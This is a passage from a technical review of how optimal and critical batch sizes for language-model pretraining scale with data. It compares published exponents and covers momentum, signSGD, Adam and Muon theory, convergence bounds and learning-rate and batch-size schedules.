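Several teams have measured the optimal batch size, the one that gives the lowest final loss for a fixed amount of data. It is usually well below the critical batch size. For 100 billion tokens of training data, Bergsma and colleagues' scaling laws give an optimal size of about 1 million tokens and a critical size of about 12 million.

Published exponents for how the best batch size grows with the amount of training data, D, range from 0.38 to 0.69. Step Law, from the company StepFun, fits a power law to the best batch size found for each amount of data in a grid of learning rates and batch sizes that took nearly a million GPU hours. Bergsma and colleagues also fitted a power law in D, but they took the learning rate from a small model and tuned the weight decay instead.

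Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained models of 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens. For each model size N and amount of data D, they fitted a quadratic surface to the losses and took its lowest point as the optimum. Their law contains both N and D. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which they had left out of the fit, its predictions differed by 10% on average from optima found in the same way.

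DeepSeek fitted a power law in which the optimal batch size grows with compute C as C^0.327. It also found that the optimal amount of data grows as C^0.475. Schaipp combined the two to get the optimal batch size as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.69. The table gives the batch sizes that the four laws imply, in millions of tokens.

| Law | Exponent of D | 10 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
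|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step Law | 0.57 | 0.30 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| Bergsma and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.42 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Ajroldi and colleagues, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.46 | 0.35 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek, converted | 0.69 | 0.65 | 3.2 | 15.5 |

(For 100 billion tokens, Ajroldi and colleagues themselves quote about 1.6 million, more than their printed formula gives.)

The first three laws give almost the same batch size at 100 billion tokens. The differences between their exponents matter mainly for extrapolation. At a trillion tokens, Step Law's batch size is 1.7 times that of Bergsma and colleagues.

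Part of DeepSeek's higher exponent may come from the conversion. Along a compute-optimal path, the model grows together with the data, so any effect of model size on the optimal batch becomes part of the exponent for D. Ajroldi and colleagues find a weak effect of model size, with exponent 0.145. If model size and data grow as DeepSeek recommends, Ajroldi's law gives a combined exponent of about 0.62, much closer to DeepSeek's 0.69. Step Law finds no dependence on model size, and neither do Bergsma and colleagues. Schaipp points out that the OpenEuroLLM runs used a different Adam setting for the larger models, which may have affected how the results scale.

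Part of the disagreement is also statistical. Near the optimum the loss is so flat that small random differences can move the apparent minimum by a factor of two or more. In Bergsma and colleagues' table, the loss at the best batch size is only 0.002 lower than at the next smaller one, while repeated runs of a smaller model had a standard deviation of just under 0.003. Schaipp refitted the Step Law data and got an exponent of 0.58 from all runs, 0.47 without the largest amount of data for each model, and 0.21 with only two randomly chosen batch sizes for each combination of model and data. (A loss formula that includes batch size gave more stable results.) A gap of 0.1 between two published exponents is therefore weak evidence about the models themselves.

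The spacing of the learning-rate grid also affects the fitted exponent. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal LR and Batch Size*, Lucas Lingle first got a data exponent that disagreed with Step Law's. He then repeated the sweep with learning rates spaced by a factor of √2, in over 1,800 runs on 128 million to 1 billion tokens, and roughly recovered Step Law's exponent. His best batch sizes took only three values: 32,768, 65,536 and 131,072 tokens. A straight line through their logarithms has a slope of about 0.56, but with so few values, the slope depends heavily on which of two neighbouring batch sizes performed better.

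### Do small batches waste data?

These laws conflict with both theories. The constant-rate law predicts that all batches below the critical size do equally well, and the hyperbola predicts that the smallest batch needs the least data. In sweeps with AdamW, however, the best batch size is hundreds of thousands or millions of tokens, and both smaller and larger batches give a higher loss. In Bergsma and colleagues' table, cutting the batch from 252 to 63 sequences raises the tuned loss by 0.016, which is more than random variation between runs would explain.

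Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* that the old account fails for modern learning-rate schedules. Many teams now use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which keeps the rate constant for most of training and lowers it at the end. The researchers trained five models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters at a constant learning rate, with batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. At first the smaller batches needed less data to reach a given loss, as the hyperbola predicts, but later in training the larger batches needed less.

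The team replaced the hyperbola with a three-piece curve. It has a minimum batch size, below which a run never reaches the target loss, and an optimal batch size, at which it needs the least data. Both rise as the target loss falls. The curve fits the measurements well, but it has ten parameters before the team requires the pieces to join smoothly.

The constant-rate law predicts the same behaviour if the learning rate does not change with the batch size, and Zhou and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.0006, for every batch. A smaller batch then has a higher η/B, so it learns faster per example but has a higher noise floor. For example, with s = 0.5, σ² = 1, η = 0.1 and constants dropped, a batch of 10 has an excess loss of 0.020 after a million examples, and a batch of 100 has 0.033. After 100 million examples, the values are 0.011 and 0.004. The curves cross at about 6 million examples.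 A batch of 10 can never get below 0.01, so reaching a lower excess loss requires a larger batch.

So the crossing does not refute the hyperbola, which assumes a well-chosen learning rate for each batch size. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to the change of schedule, but McCandlish and colleagues also trained at constant learning rates. The difference is that McCandlish and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each batch size. The new curve is useful for someone who has already fixed the learning rate and wants to choose a batch size. It probably exaggerates the disadvantage of small batches in a complete run, because it describes the loss before the final learning-rate decay, and Ajroldi and colleagues found that decay generally lowered the loss more when the batch was small.

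Most sweeps for the optimal batch size tuned the learning rate or the weight decay, so a fixed learning rate cannot explain all of their results. But they often left Adam's other settings at fixed values. Adam divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients. At each step it multiplies the old average by β₂, often 0.95, and adds the new squared gradient with weight 1 − β₂. With β₂ = 0.95, a gradient's influence halves every 13.5 steps. That is 7 million tokens for batches of 0.52 million tokens, but only about 7,000 tokens when each batch is a single sequence of 512 tokens. The average is then based on very little data and fluctuates strongly.

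In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) propose keeping this half-life constant in tokens. When the batch shrinks from 512 sequences to one, β₂ rises from 0.95 to 0.95^(1/512), or about 0.9999. They tested this on a model with 30 million parameters and 600 million tokens of text, using batches of 1 to 4,096 sequences and tuning the learning rate and decay settings together for each batch size. Adam and three other optimizers, including SGD without momentum, all did best with the smallest batch. Larger batches gave worse results and larger differences between optimizers.

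Marek and colleagues also repeated the experiments of an earlier study that found a U-shaped curve of loss against batch size. Slowing the decay of the squared-gradient average was enough to make small batches competitive, and they call the original result an artefact of incomplete tuning. At a larger scale, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on 2.5 billion tokens reached about the same lowest loss with batches of 1 and 512 sequences, and training was less sensitive to its settings with the smaller batch. They report that small batches did as well as or better than larger ones in a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

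The evidence from Bergsma and colleagues points in the same direction. With default settings, training with a batch of 63 sequences gave a loss 0.032 higher than training with the best batch size. Tuning the learning rate reduced the gap to 0.020, and tuning the weight decay reduced it to 0.016, so half of the apparent penalty came from a badly chosen weight decay. The team kept Adam's β₂ at 0.95 throughout and name Adam's decay settings as a possible cause of the rest. McCandlish and colleagues had seen similar deviations from the hyperbola at very small batches in some Atari games, and suspected momentum or other settings.

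If this explanation is right, the optimal batch size in an AdamW sweep is a compromise between two unrelated effects. Large batches waste data because they allow too few steps, while small batches do badly because the optimizer's settings do not suit them. The second effect depends on the settings each team chooses, which would help explain why published exponents vary more for the optimal batch size than for the critical batch size.

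Marek and colleagues showed that small batches need not waste data in the runs they tested. This is less certain for much larger runs, because they did the exhaustive search only with the 30-million-parameter model and used rules derived from it at larger scales. Few teams have a reason to check, since very small batches leave most of a large computer idle. Marek and colleagues recommend the smallest batch that still runs the hardware at full speed, and they advise most users against gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several small batches before each step to imitate a larger batch.

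A theoretical bound also suggests that the optimum could be real. Schaipp cites it for a family of methods that fix the length of each step and use the gradient only for its direction. With the best learning rate, the excess loss is at most a constant times 1/√B + 1/√K. For a fixed amount of data, this bound is lowest when B is proportional to √D, an exponent of 0.5, which is within the range of the published fits. In this bound, lowering the learning rate cannot make up for a small batch. But the bound is only an upper limit on the loss, so small batches could do better than it suggests. Adam resembles these methods because it also rescales its steps, and its noise term need not depend on η/B as SGD's does.

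## How momentum and sign-based optimizers change the noise term

The noise term η/B and the critical batch size derived from it apply to plain SGD. Most large models are trained with optimizers that use momentum, rescale the gradient, or do both. Each technique changes how the noise depends on batch size.

### Polyak momentum

Polyak momentum, also called heavy-ball momentum, adds a fraction m of the previous step to each new one:

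w_(k+1) = w_k − ηg_k + m(w_k − w_(k−1)),

where w_k is the list of weights after k steps and g_k is the minibatch gradient. The momentum factor m lies between 0 and 1. A gradient g first moves the weights by ηg, then by mηg in the next step, by m²ηg in the one after, and so on. The total is ηg/(1 − m), so with m = 0.9 each gradient eventually has ten times the effect. The error in the gradient grows by the same factor.

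In *Momentum in large-batch training*, Wang and colleagues prove that the excess loss follows the SGD law with η replaced by η/(1 − m):

X ≍ (ηK/(1 − m))^(−s) + σ²η/((1 − m)B).

The law applies after an initial period of roughly 1/(1 − m) steps. Because the effective rate η/(1 − m) appears in both terms, Polyak momentum doesn't improve the trade-off between signal and noise. For D examples, the best value of η/((1 − m)B) is still about D^(−s/(1+s)), and the excess loss still falls as D^(−s/(1+s)).

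With momentum, training can stay stable at a much larger effective learning rate than with plain SGD, up to about the batch size B, even though the limit on η is about the same. Above that rate, feedback from sampling noise makes training diverge. Momentum can therefore keep the best ratio of effective rate to batch size at large batch sizes, which SGD cannot do once η reaches its limit.

Too much momentum slows learning in steep directions, because the weights overshoot and oscillate. Each step multiplies the size of these oscillations by √m, whatever the curvature. With learning rate η = 0.1 and momentum m = 0.99, an error in a weight of curvature 1 takes about 460 steps to fall tenfold, compared with 22 without momentum, while a weight of curvature 0.00001 learns 100 times faster than it would without momentum.

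A run therefore has to last longer than about 1/(1 − m) steps, and this determines Polyak's critical batch size. With η = 1, the best ratio requires 1/(1 − m) = B × D^(−s/(1+s)). Setting this equal to the number of steps, D/B, gives

B = D^((2s+1)/(2s+2)).

For s = 0.5, the exponent is 2/3, compared with 1/3 for SGD. Ignoring constants, a run on a billion examples then has a critical batch size of a million instead of 1,000, and takes a thousand steps at that batch size instead of a million.

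### Nesterov momentum

Nesterov momentum uses the same update but computes the gradient at the look-ahead point w_k + m(w_k − w_(k−1)), where momentum alone would take the weights. Along a direction with curvature λ, this is equivalent to Polyak momentum with the factor m(1 − ηλ). The factor stays close to m in flat directions but is smaller in steep ones, which makes oscillations and noise decay faster there.

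The effect on the noise floor can be calculated for small η. Write R for the effective rate η/(1 − m). Under Polyak momentum, one weight has a floor of (σ²/4B) × λR, which keeps growing with R. Under Nesterov momentum, the floor is about

(σ²/4B) × λR/(1 + λR),

which never exceeds σ²/(4B). The weights close to this ceiling are those with curvature above 1/R, which are roughly the first R^(1/q). When R is large, the total floor is therefore proportional to R^(1/q)/B instead of R/B. With q = 2 and R = 100, Nesterov's floor is about eleven times lower than Polyak's.

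The signal term is the same for both methods, so Nesterov momentum improves the trade-off only when R exceeds 1, which requires a batch above SGD's critical size. For s = 0.5 and q = 2, the data exponent of the loss with Nesterov momentum is 1/3 for small batches and rises to 0.4 when B grows as D^0.6. If B grows faster, the exponent falls because the run has too few steps. With Polyak momentum or SGD, the exponent never exceeds 1/3. The table gives the excess loss after a billion examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

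| Batch size | Steps | SGD | Polyak | Nesterov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 32,000 | 32,000 | 0.0056 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| 250,000 | 4,000 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.00025 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 16 million | 63 | 0.13 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

Wang and colleagues checked each part of this theory in simulated regression. As predicted, with m ≈ 0.984 and q = 1.5, the largest stable learning rate grew as B for Polyak and as B^q for Nesterov before levelling off. For s = 0.3 and q = 4, the measured slopes of loss against data closely matched the predicted exponents, which are 0.23 for Polyak and 0.30 for Nesterov when B = D^0.4, and 0.12 for both when B = D^0.8.

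On ImageNet, Polyak momentum matched SGD's best loss over a wider range of batch sizes, and with large batches Nesterov momentum reached a lower loss than either. These results agree with the theory only qualitatively, since the experiments did not measure exponents. The theory also assumes a constant learning rate, and the experiments did not include language models.

### Where the square-root rule comes from

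SignSGD moves every weight by the same distance η and uses the gradient only to choose the direction. Adam behaves similarly because it divides each component of the gradient by the root mean square of its recent values.

*Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021) gives a simple reason why Adam's learning rate η should grow with the square root of the batch size B. Well below the critical batch size, most of a minibatch gradient is noise, so its root mean square, which Adam divides by, is proportional to 1/√B. Quadrupling the batch halves this divisor, which doubles the average progress per step. But the same data now allows only a quarter as many steps, so η also has to double to keep total progress the same. Scaling η as √B also preserves the noise, because Adam's random steps have a size of about η at any batch size, which makes their variance per example η²/B.

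The paper tested the rule on agents that learn to play 16 video games. Square-root adjustment preserved performance across batch sizes better than linear adjustment.

*On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* derived the square-root rule from a stochastic differential equation for Adam. The full rule also increases 1 − β₁ (where β₁ is Adam's momentum factor) and 1 − β₂ in proportion to the batch size, so that both of Adam's running averages cover the same amount of data. For β₂, this is nearly the same as the constant half-life in tokens that Marek and colleagues proposed. In the 2022 experiments, the rule preserved the performance of two language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. *How to Scale Hyperparameters as Batch Size Increases* reports that the team could not find a batch size at which the rule failed.

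The exponent of one half depends on two conditions. First, Adam's average of squared gradients has to keep up with changes in the noise. McCandlish and colleagues note that it may be too slow with β₂ near 0.999, which pushes the best exponent back towards 1. Second, the minibatch noise has to be larger than the true gradient. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and a weight's true gradient is positive and one hundredth of the single-example noise. The average sign of the minibatch gradient is then 0.08 for a batch of 100 and 0.16 for a batch of 400, so quadrupling the batch doubles the progress per step. Quadrupling it from 40,000 to 160,000 only raises the average sign from 0.95 to 1.00. Beyond that, a larger batch adds almost nothing to the progress per step, and η would have to grow linearly with batch size to make up for the smaller number of steps.

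In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) tuned the learning rate of signSGD with momentum for a single weight in a noisy quadratic model. The best rate grew roughly as √B when the noise was large relative to curvature, and nearly linearly with B when the noise was small. A network contains both high-noise and low-noise directions in this sense, so no single exponent suits all of them.

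### When signSGD beats SGD

Wang and colleagues extend memory-kernel theory to signSGD in *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD*. While noise dominates, the average step in a weight is proportional to its true gradient divided by the noise in that gradient. The true gradient is λⱼeⱼ, and noise-curvature alignment makes the noise proportional to √λⱼ, so the weight learns at a rate proportional to √λⱼ, instead of λⱼ as in SGD. For two weights with variances of 1 and 0.0001, the first learns 10,000 times faster than the second under SGD, but only 100 times faster under signSGD.

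| | SGD | signSGD |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic time after K steps | ηK | √B × ηK |
| Noise added per unit of intrinsic time | η/B | η/√B |
| Signal term | t^(−s) | t^(−2s) |
| Memory kernel at age a | a^(−(2−1/q)) | a^(−(2−2/q)) |

SignSGD learns flat features sooner, but it also injects more noise into them, and old noise fades more slowly. At a constant learning rate, with σ² = 1 and q above 2, its law is

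X ≍ ((η/√B)D)^(−2s) + η/√B.

The ratio η/√B replaces η/B, which gives the square-root rule. For q between 1 and 2, signSGD has long memory, so its noise term keeps growing at a constant learning rate. SGD has this problem only when q is 1 or lower.

Wang and colleagues compare the optimizers using learning rates that decay to zero, tuning the schedule for each optimizer. The next table gives the resulting exponents for q = 4. A critical batch exponent of zero means the critical batch size does not grow with the amount of data.

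| Source exponent s | SGD data exponent | signSGD data exponent | SGD critical batch exponent | signSGD critical batch exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

When s is below 1 − 1/q, signSGD needs less data than SGD, which cannot learn the flat features in time even at its largest stable learning rate. On easier tasks, both optimizers reach the exponent sq/(sq + 1), the best any method can guarantee for this kind of regression, and signSGD's remaining advantage is its larger critical batch size. With s = 1 and a billion examples, signSGD needs about 4,000 steps, compared with 16 million for SGD, ignoring constants.

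For language models, where q is close to 1, nearly every task is easy in this sense, so the theory predicts larger batches but no saving in data. With q = 1 and s = 0.35, the critical batch exponent would be 0.26 for SGD and 0.63 for signSGD. The measured exponents of 0.46 and 0.47, from runs with Adam and AdamW, lie between these two values.

The advantage of signSGD depends on the features lining up with individual weights and on the noise being stronger in some directions than in others. In simulations, rotating the features so that each weight affected many of them removed much of the advantage, as did making the noise equally strong in all directions. Real networks may not meet either condition.

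The team also trained language models of about 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. They fitted the law to loss curves for batch sizes of 64 and 128, and it accurately predicted the curve for 256 with both signSGD and Adam. It captured the effect of batch size better than the SGD law did. But the fit has seven free parameters and was tested only at twice the largest fitted batch size, so the result supports the √B dependence more than the claims about data efficiency.

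*Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* studies the case without label noise, using random mixtures of features and batches of one example. In this case, SGD's noise shrinks with its gradients, but signSGD's steps stay the same size at a constant learning rate η, so it still has a noise floor. For q above 1, this floor is proportional to η²N, and more steps do not lower it.

The learning rate therefore has to fall as the compute budget grows. Once tuned, signSGD has the same compute exponents as SGD in Phases I and II, and better ones in most of Phases III and IV, where noise limits SGD. For q = s = 2, signSGD has a loss exponent of 0.8, the same as exact gradient descent, compared with 0.75 for SGD. The paper conjectures that Adam follows the same law when β₂ is close to 1, and its simulations with Adam matched the predicted exponents.

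### Schedules from convergence bounds

The optimal batch size proportional to √D came from a convergence bound, an upper limit on the loss. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (Shulgin, von Rütte and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed bound for optimizers that average recent gradients and then take a step of fixed length. It covers normalized SGD, which keeps only the direction of the averaged gradient; signSGD with momentum; and Muon, which makes the update to a weight matrix equally strong in all directions.

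Up to constant factors, the bound they use is

Δ/(ηK) + τ/((1 − m)√B × K) + τ√((1 − m)/B) + hη/(1 − m).

It limits the smallest expected size of the gradient during K steps. Δ is the initial excess loss, τ is the typical error of a single-example gradient, and h is the largest curvature. The first term is large when the steps are too short or too few. The second comes from the error of the first minibatch, which stays in the average for about 1/(1 − m) steps. The third is the noise that remains after averaging. The last comes from steps that are too long and from gradients computed before the weights moved.

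The third term does not contain η because shortening a fixed-length step does not change its chance of pointing the wrong way. Only using a larger batch or averaging gradients over more steps can reduce this noise. *Phases of Muon* (2026) combines the two into an effective batch size of B(1 + m)/(1 − m), which is 39B for m = 0.95. It finds that Muon evens out learning speeds only in directions where the gradient is distinguishable from noise at this effective batch size, and that signSGD is better than Muon on some problems even with large batches.

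To get schedules, Shulgin and colleagues set K = D/B and minimize the bound.

| Settings tuned | B | 1 − m | η | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η and B | D^(1/2) | fixed | D^(−1/4) | D^(−1/4) |
| η and m | fixed | D^(−1/2) | D^(−3/4) | D^(−1/4) |
| η, m and B | D^(1/6) | D^(−1/3) | D^(−7/12) | D^(−1/4) |

If the amount of data D grows 100-fold and momentum is fixed, the batch size B should grow tenfold and the learning rate should fall to about a third. If the batch size is fixed instead, the momentum coefficient m should rise, for example from 0.9 to 0.99, and the learning rate should fall by a factor of 32. At fixed momentum and any given batch size, the best learning rate is proportional to √(B/D), so it again follows the square-root rule for batch size.

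All three schedules give the same exponent for the bound. So does any other schedule in which the batch size grows no faster than √D and m and η change with it. The exponent 1/6 comes only from the small second term. Holding both m and B fixed is worse, because the third term then becomes a noise floor that no learning rate can lower. These results fit the evidence from Marek and colleagues that small batches do well when Adam's averaging is adjusted for them.

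### How much the exponents depend on the assumptions

The bound assumes that the error of a minibatch gradient falls as B^(−1/2). Shulgin and colleagues replace this with B^(−z) and find that, after tuning η and m, the bound is proportional to D^(−1/4) × B^(1/4 − z/2). At z = ½, the bound doesn't depend on batch size. Increasing the batch from 1 to 1,000 raises the bound by about 40% at z = 0.4, where the smallest batch is best, and lowers it by about 30% at z = 0.6. Correlated examples and heavy-tailed noise, in which rare examples have enormous gradients, can both make z smaller than ½.

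With fixed momentum, the exponent moves in the opposite direction. The best batch size is proportional to D^(1/(1+2z)), so the exponent is 0.5 for z = ½ and 0.56 for z = 0.4. If averaging removes less noise, the run needs a larger batch because m is fixed.

Besides the AdamW fits already compared, Shulgin and colleagues list two measured exponents for how the optimal batch size grows with data: 0.45 for a Muon-type optimizer, close to the fixed-momentum schedule's 0.5, and 0.82 for diffusion language models. The learning rates agree less well. The bound predicts that the best rate falls as D^(−1/4), and the study of the Muon-type optimizer found an exponent of −0.28. But Step Law and the diffusion study found that the best rate rises with data, with exponents of about 0.3. Shulgin and colleagues show that a rate tuned together with momentum can rise if the batch size grows faster than D^(3/4).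 This might apply to the diffusion models, but not to Step Law, where the batch exponent is only 0.57.

They also trained a 160-million-parameter language model on up to 5 billion tokens. The best learning rate was 0.001 for batches of 32, 0.003 for 128 and 0.01 for 512. It rose with batch size, as predicted, but the rates they tried were about a factor of three apart, too coarse to distinguish square-root from linear scaling.

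Minimizing the bound guarantees that, with the recommended settings, the gradient shrinks at least as fast as D^(−1/4) on every loss function that meets the assumptions. This does not show that other settings do worse, because the gap between the bound and the true value may depend on B, m and η. Because the bound covers the worst case, it gives the same exponent for every task, whereas the regression exponents depend on s and q. It also limits the gradient rather than the loss, and in a flat direction the gradient can be small while the loss is still high. The approach is most useful for showing which settings can compensate for each other and for suggesting formulas to fit to data, such as a three-term loss law for language models.

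### Testing the rules on Muon

Dang and colleagues tested both kinds of derivation on Muon, using AdamW for the parameters that Muon does not handle. Their stochastic differential equation gives a learning rate proportional to the batch size B, with momentum adjusted to cover the same amount of data. Their convergence bound gives a learning rate proportional to √B, with fixed momentum. They tuned a language model at a batch size of 128,000 tokens, then increased the batch size to as much as 2 million tokens while keeping the total training data at 1.7 billion tokens.

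At 1 million tokens and above, both rules did worse than leaving every setting unchanged. The best of 216 candidate rules kept the learning rates fixed and raised Muon's weight decay in proportion to B. For an image classifier, the square-root rule gave losses within 0.006 of those from full retuning. The best rules in both settings left the momentum factors unchanged, although the differential equation implies that momentum should be lower for larger batches.

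A second experiment suggests why the square-root rule failed for the language model. At several points in a small-batch run, the team switched to batches 16 times as large and raised the learning rate fourfold. This increased the loss compared with continuing on small batches. They then repeated the switch but kept small-batch updates in the 768 steepest of about 85 million directions. For switches during the main part of training, this removed 35% to 59.5% of the increase in loss, while keeping small-batch updates in 768 random directions changed the increase by at most 3%. The signal is most likely to exceed the noise in the steepest directions, so a fourfold increase in the learning rate may be too small for them. But the experiment did not measure the noise in each direction, and the benefit disappeared for switches near the end of training, when the learning rate was decaying.

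## Lowering the noise by learning-rate decay, larger batches and averaging

The noise floor is proportional to η/B, so a lower learning rate or a larger batch reduces it. But under a fixed data budget D, both also shorten the intrinsic time, (η/B)D, because a lower η slows progress per step and a larger B leaves fewer steps.

Changing η or B during the run avoids most of this cost, because noise from the end of training matters most. Later steps have had little time to remove it. The functional scaling law of Li and colleagues makes this explicit by putting η/B inside the integral over past noise:

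X(t) ≍ S(t) + ∫₀ᵗ m(t − r) [S(r) + σ²] × η(r)/B(r) dr,

where η(r) and B(r) are the values at intrinsic time r. For q = 2 and a constant η/B, 96% of the noise floor comes from the last 100 units of intrinsic time, which is only the last 1% of a run of 10,000 units. The rest of the run can use a high η/B and make fast progress.

### Decaying the learning rate

Exponential decay multiplies the learning rate by the same factor at every step. Li and colleagues let it fall from a peak η₀ to η₀/K over K steps. The intrinsic time of the run is then T ≈ η₀K/ln K, and the excess loss has the same form as in Lin and colleagues' law:

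X ≍ N^(−sq) + T^(−s) + (σ²η₀/B) × min(N, T^(1/q))/T.

The final learning rate adds a smaller term, σ²η₀/(BK). In a wide model, decay therefore reduces the noise floor from its value at the peak learning rate by a factor of T^(1−1/q), ignoring constants. For q = 2 and T = 10,000, this factor is 100.

This factor follows from the memory kernel. A learning rate that falls exponentially per step falls linearly in intrinsic time, because each step covers less intrinsic time as the rate falls. When the remaining intrinsic time is a, the rate is about η₀a/T, and the kernel weights the noise injected then by a^(−(2−1/q)). The product is proportional to a^(−(1−1/q))/T. Integrating this over the whole run gives a total proportional to T^(1/q)/T.

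The drawback is the factor of ln K. In a run of a million steps, ln K is about 14, so exponential decay gives only a fourteenth of the intrinsic time that the peak rate would give if it stayed constant. The warmup-stable-decay schedule avoids most of this loss by decaying the rate only at the end. If the constant phase contributes intrinsic time T₁ and the decay phase T₂, the law becomes

X ≍ N^(−sq) + (T₁ + T₂)^(−s) + (σ²η₀/B) × min(N, T₂^(1/q))/T₂.

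The signal term depends on the whole run, but the noise term depends only on the decay phase. The table, which ignores constants, compares the schedules for a very wide model with s = 0.4, q = 2 and σ² = 1, trained on a billion examples at batch size one.

| Schedule | Intrinsic time | Signal term | Noise term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, η = 1 | 1 billion | 0.00025 | 1 |
| Constant, best η (0.0027) | 2.7 million | 0.0027 | 0.0027 |
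| Exponential decay from η = 1 | 48 million | 0.00084 | 0.00014 |
| Warmup-stable-decay from η = 1, last 20% decaying | 810 million | 0.00027 | 0.00032 |

With learning-rate decay, noise still lowers the exponent of the loss if s is above 1 − 1/q, as in Lin and colleagues' law. Li and colleagues call tasks with s below this boundary hard and the others easy. The next table gives the excess loss with tuned settings.

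| Schedule | Budget | Hard task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Data | D^(−s/(1+s)) | D^(−s/(1+s)) |
| Exponential decay | Data | (D/ln D)^(−s) | (D/ln D)^(−sq/(1+sq)) |
| Warmup-stable-decay | Data | D^(−s) | D^(−sq/(1+sq)) × (ln D)^((sq−s)/(1+sq)) |
| Constant | Compute | C^(−sq/(1+q+sq)) | C^(−sq/(1+q+sq)) |
| Exponential decay | Compute | (C/ln C)^(−sq/(1+q)) | (C/ln C)^(−sq/(2+sq)) |
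| Warmup-stable-decay | Compute | C^(−sq/(1+q)) | C^(−sq/(2+sq)) × (ln C)^((sq−s)/(2+sq)) |

With q = 2, the boundary is at s = 0.5, so s = 0.4 is a hard task. On this task, warmup-stable-decay restores the compute exponent of exact gradient descent, 0.267, while the best constant learning rate gives 0.211. Exponential decay also reaches 0.267, but with a logarithmic penalty.

On a hard task, the decay phase can also take up a smaller share of the run as D grows. T₂ only has to grow as D^(s/(1−1/q)), or D^0.8 in this example, to bring the noise down to the level of the signal term. The decay phase then needs a share of the steps of about D^(−0.2) × ln D. Ignoring constants, this is a third for a billion examples and a ninth for a trillion. Li and colleagues note that language-model teams typically use 10% to 20% of steps for decay.

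At q = 1, close to the value measured for language models, learning-rate decay doesn't change the exponents but does remove a logarithmic factor. The noise term grows as ln T at a constant learning rate, but stays bounded if the rate decays linearly in intrinsic time. After 1,000 units of intrinsic time, the noise term differs about sevenfold between the two schedules.

Li and colleagues tested the law on language models with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters. They fitted it to runs with the 8-1-1 schedule, which divides the learning rate by √10 after 80% of the tokens and again after 90%, and then used it to predict the loss curves for cosine decay and warmup-stable-decay.

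They also used a fitted law to search for the schedule with the lowest final loss. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the search produced a long constant phase followed by a decay to far below the usual tenth of the peak learning rate. This schedule gave a lower final loss in training than any of the three standard schedules. This result is stronger evidence for the law than a good fit, because the search could have exploited errors in the law, but it comes from a single model and a single data budget.

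### The path of B/η

The functional scaling law contains η and B only as a ratio, so a schedule can change either one with the same effect, as long as B/η follows the same path in intrinsic time. Wang, Liu and Chen confirmed this in 300-million-parameter runs, which used the nanoGPT codebase and 6.5 billion tokens. The plain-SGD runs all shared the first 5.2 billion tokens of training. After that, one run lowered the learning rate and its partner raised the batch size. In each short block of training, the first run took g steps with 16 sequences each and a learning rate of 0.005/g, while its partner took one step with 16g sequences and a learning rate of 0.005. Both runs thus used the same 16g sequences, advanced intrinsic time by 0.005 and had a B/η of 3,200g. Their loss curves nearly coincided in intrinsic time, even as g rose to 10.

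With Muon, the curves coincided only when the team matched B/η² and measured progress by the sum of η². This agrees with the square-root rule, since B/η² stays constant when η grows as √B. But the team chose these quantities from a short calibration run and did not derive them from its SGD theory.

In a separate experiment, Wang, Liu and Chen trained a 30-million-parameter model for 196,608 steps at a constant rate, then continued it in eleven runs with batches of 8. In each run, B/η grew as a different power of intrinsic time, with exponents from 0 to 2. At the same intrinsic time, faster growth gave a lower loss, but the improvement became smaller at high exponents. The runs used different amounts of data because a lower learning rate needs more steps to cover the same intrinsic time. The run with exponent 2 took about 80 times as many steps as the run with a constant rate. The experiment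 therefore shows that the ratio affects the loss, but not which schedule is best for a fixed data budget.

Their theory explains the diminishing returns. If B/η grows as t^h and q is above 1, the noise term falls as t^(−h) for h up to the kernel's exponent, 2 − 1/q. Raising h further doesn't help, because noise from early in training fades at the kernel's rate whatever happens later. h must be at least s to keep the t^(−s) decay of gradient descent. If q is below 1, noise accumulates, and the noise term falls only if h exceeds 1/q − 1.

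Li, Bu and Xu (2026) report apparently contrary evidence in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model with AdamW for 10,000 steps and 2.6 billion tokens, using nine combinations of schedule and peak learning rate. For each combination, they compared a decaying learning rate with a growing batch that gave the same ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, at every step. The decaying learning rate always gave a lower loss, by 0.017 to 0.743, and they conclude that η/B does not determine the training dynamics.

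But these runs matched η/B at each step, which did not match it at equal intrinsic time. To use the same total data, each growing-batch run needed a constant learning rate below the average of the decaying one. For cosine decay to a tenth of the peak, the constant rate is 0.32 of the peak and the decaying rate averages 0.55, so the growing-batch run covered only 57% of the decaying run's intrinsic time. This fits the results, where the gaps were largest at the lowest peak rate, at which slow progress hurts most. AdamW should also follow the square-root rule, so η/B is the wrong ratio to match. The experiment still shows that replacing learning-rate decay with batch growth step by step can do considerable harm.

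### The best batch-size schedule

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, use the functional scaling law to find the best batch size at each moment for a constant learning rate and a fixed amount of data. Without constants, the problem is to choose the training time T and the batch size b(t) that minimize

T^(−s) + ∫₀ᵀ m(T − t)/b(t) dt,

where the integral of b(t) must equal D and the batch cannot fall below some minimum.

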